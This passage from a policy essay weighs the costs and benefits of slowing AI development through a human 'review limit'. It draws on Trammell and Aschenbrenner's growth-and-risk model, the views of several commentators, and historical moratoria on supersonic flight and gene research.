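But the basic model leaves out the danger of developing AI too fast, which is the danger a review limit is mainly meant to reduce. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider it separately. Suppose the hazard at any moment is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power z. Doubling the speed multiplies that hazard by 2^z but halves the time taken, so the total danger is multiplied by 2^(z − 1). If z = 1, each experiment carries the same risk at any speed, so going faster doesn't change the total danger. If z = 2, doubling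 the speed doubles it. Unreviewed AI research could easily have a z above 1, because mistakes accumulate faster than people can find them.

They also show that faster progress can make a catastrophe certain when safety improves on a fixed schedule. Human review is close to this case, because reviewers read no faster when AI agents write more. The main result is also about speeding up all technology equally. They accept that it may be better to advance vaccines and hold back tools for engineering viruses, and a review limit would likewise slow one kind of research while leaving others alone.

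Counting both dangers gives a more balanced picture. If existing dangers and the danger from rushing contribute equally to a total risk of about 10% at today's pace, and z = 2, then the risk is about 12% at either half or twice that pace and about 40% at ten times that pace. These numbers are invented, but they show how a limit that prevents a tenfold acceleration could be very valuable while one that halves today's speed does harm. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later summary of the work, argues that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and may well be high. Below that rate, slowing down reduces both income and safety.

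### How slow, and for how long

Many supporters of pacing say they do not want progress to fall below today's speed. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser who signed the July letter, says he wants a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". Amodei also expects that progress "will still seem fast".

These assurances make sense if AI is about to accelerate enormously. The economist Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that fully automated research could produce an improvement each day that recently took three to six months. A limit of one such improvement a month would allow progress three to six times as fast as today's, but only about a thirtieth as fast as it could be. People who expect no such acceleration take "slow down" to mean less progress than they have now. Mowshowitz argues that progress at the pace supporters propose may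 be faster than the progress their opponents have in mind.

Supporters of a strict review limit can't simply use Ball's answer to the worry about lost benefits, because such a limit is different from what Ball describes. If people had to read and understand everything today, a frontier company might lose up to half its present speed. Progress could exceed today's rate only if people became much better at reviewing, or if the rule let AI do some of the checking.

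Slower plans must reduce risk more to be worthwhile. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, Plan A's target of around 2040 would delay it by ten years. On the original break-even assumptions, that delay is justified if it cuts the chance of disaster by about 7 percentage points. That is a large reduction, but the people who propose such plans usually think the danger is much greater than 7%.

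A temporary limit might also become permanent. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force in 2025 when Trump ordered regulators to lift it. Other limits have ended much sooner. Biologists stopped some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules within two years. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and three years later it began to allow funding again case by case.

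AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to get a limit lifted, which makes a fifty-year ban less likely. But the leading companies might want to keep a limit that protected them from competition. Even a small chance that a temporary limit becomes entrenched adds a lot to the expected loss of benefits. If a one-year limit had a 10% chance of lasting 20 years, it would have to cut the risk of disaster by about 2 percentage points, instead of 0.75, to justify the delay.

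A review limit has no end date, so how long it holds back progress depends on whether people can keep learning to understand stronger AI. The limit loosens as their understanding improves, without anyone having to repeal it. But if people reach a point where they can't understand stronger AI, the limit stops progress permanently, and its supporters would have to decide whether they had wanted that.
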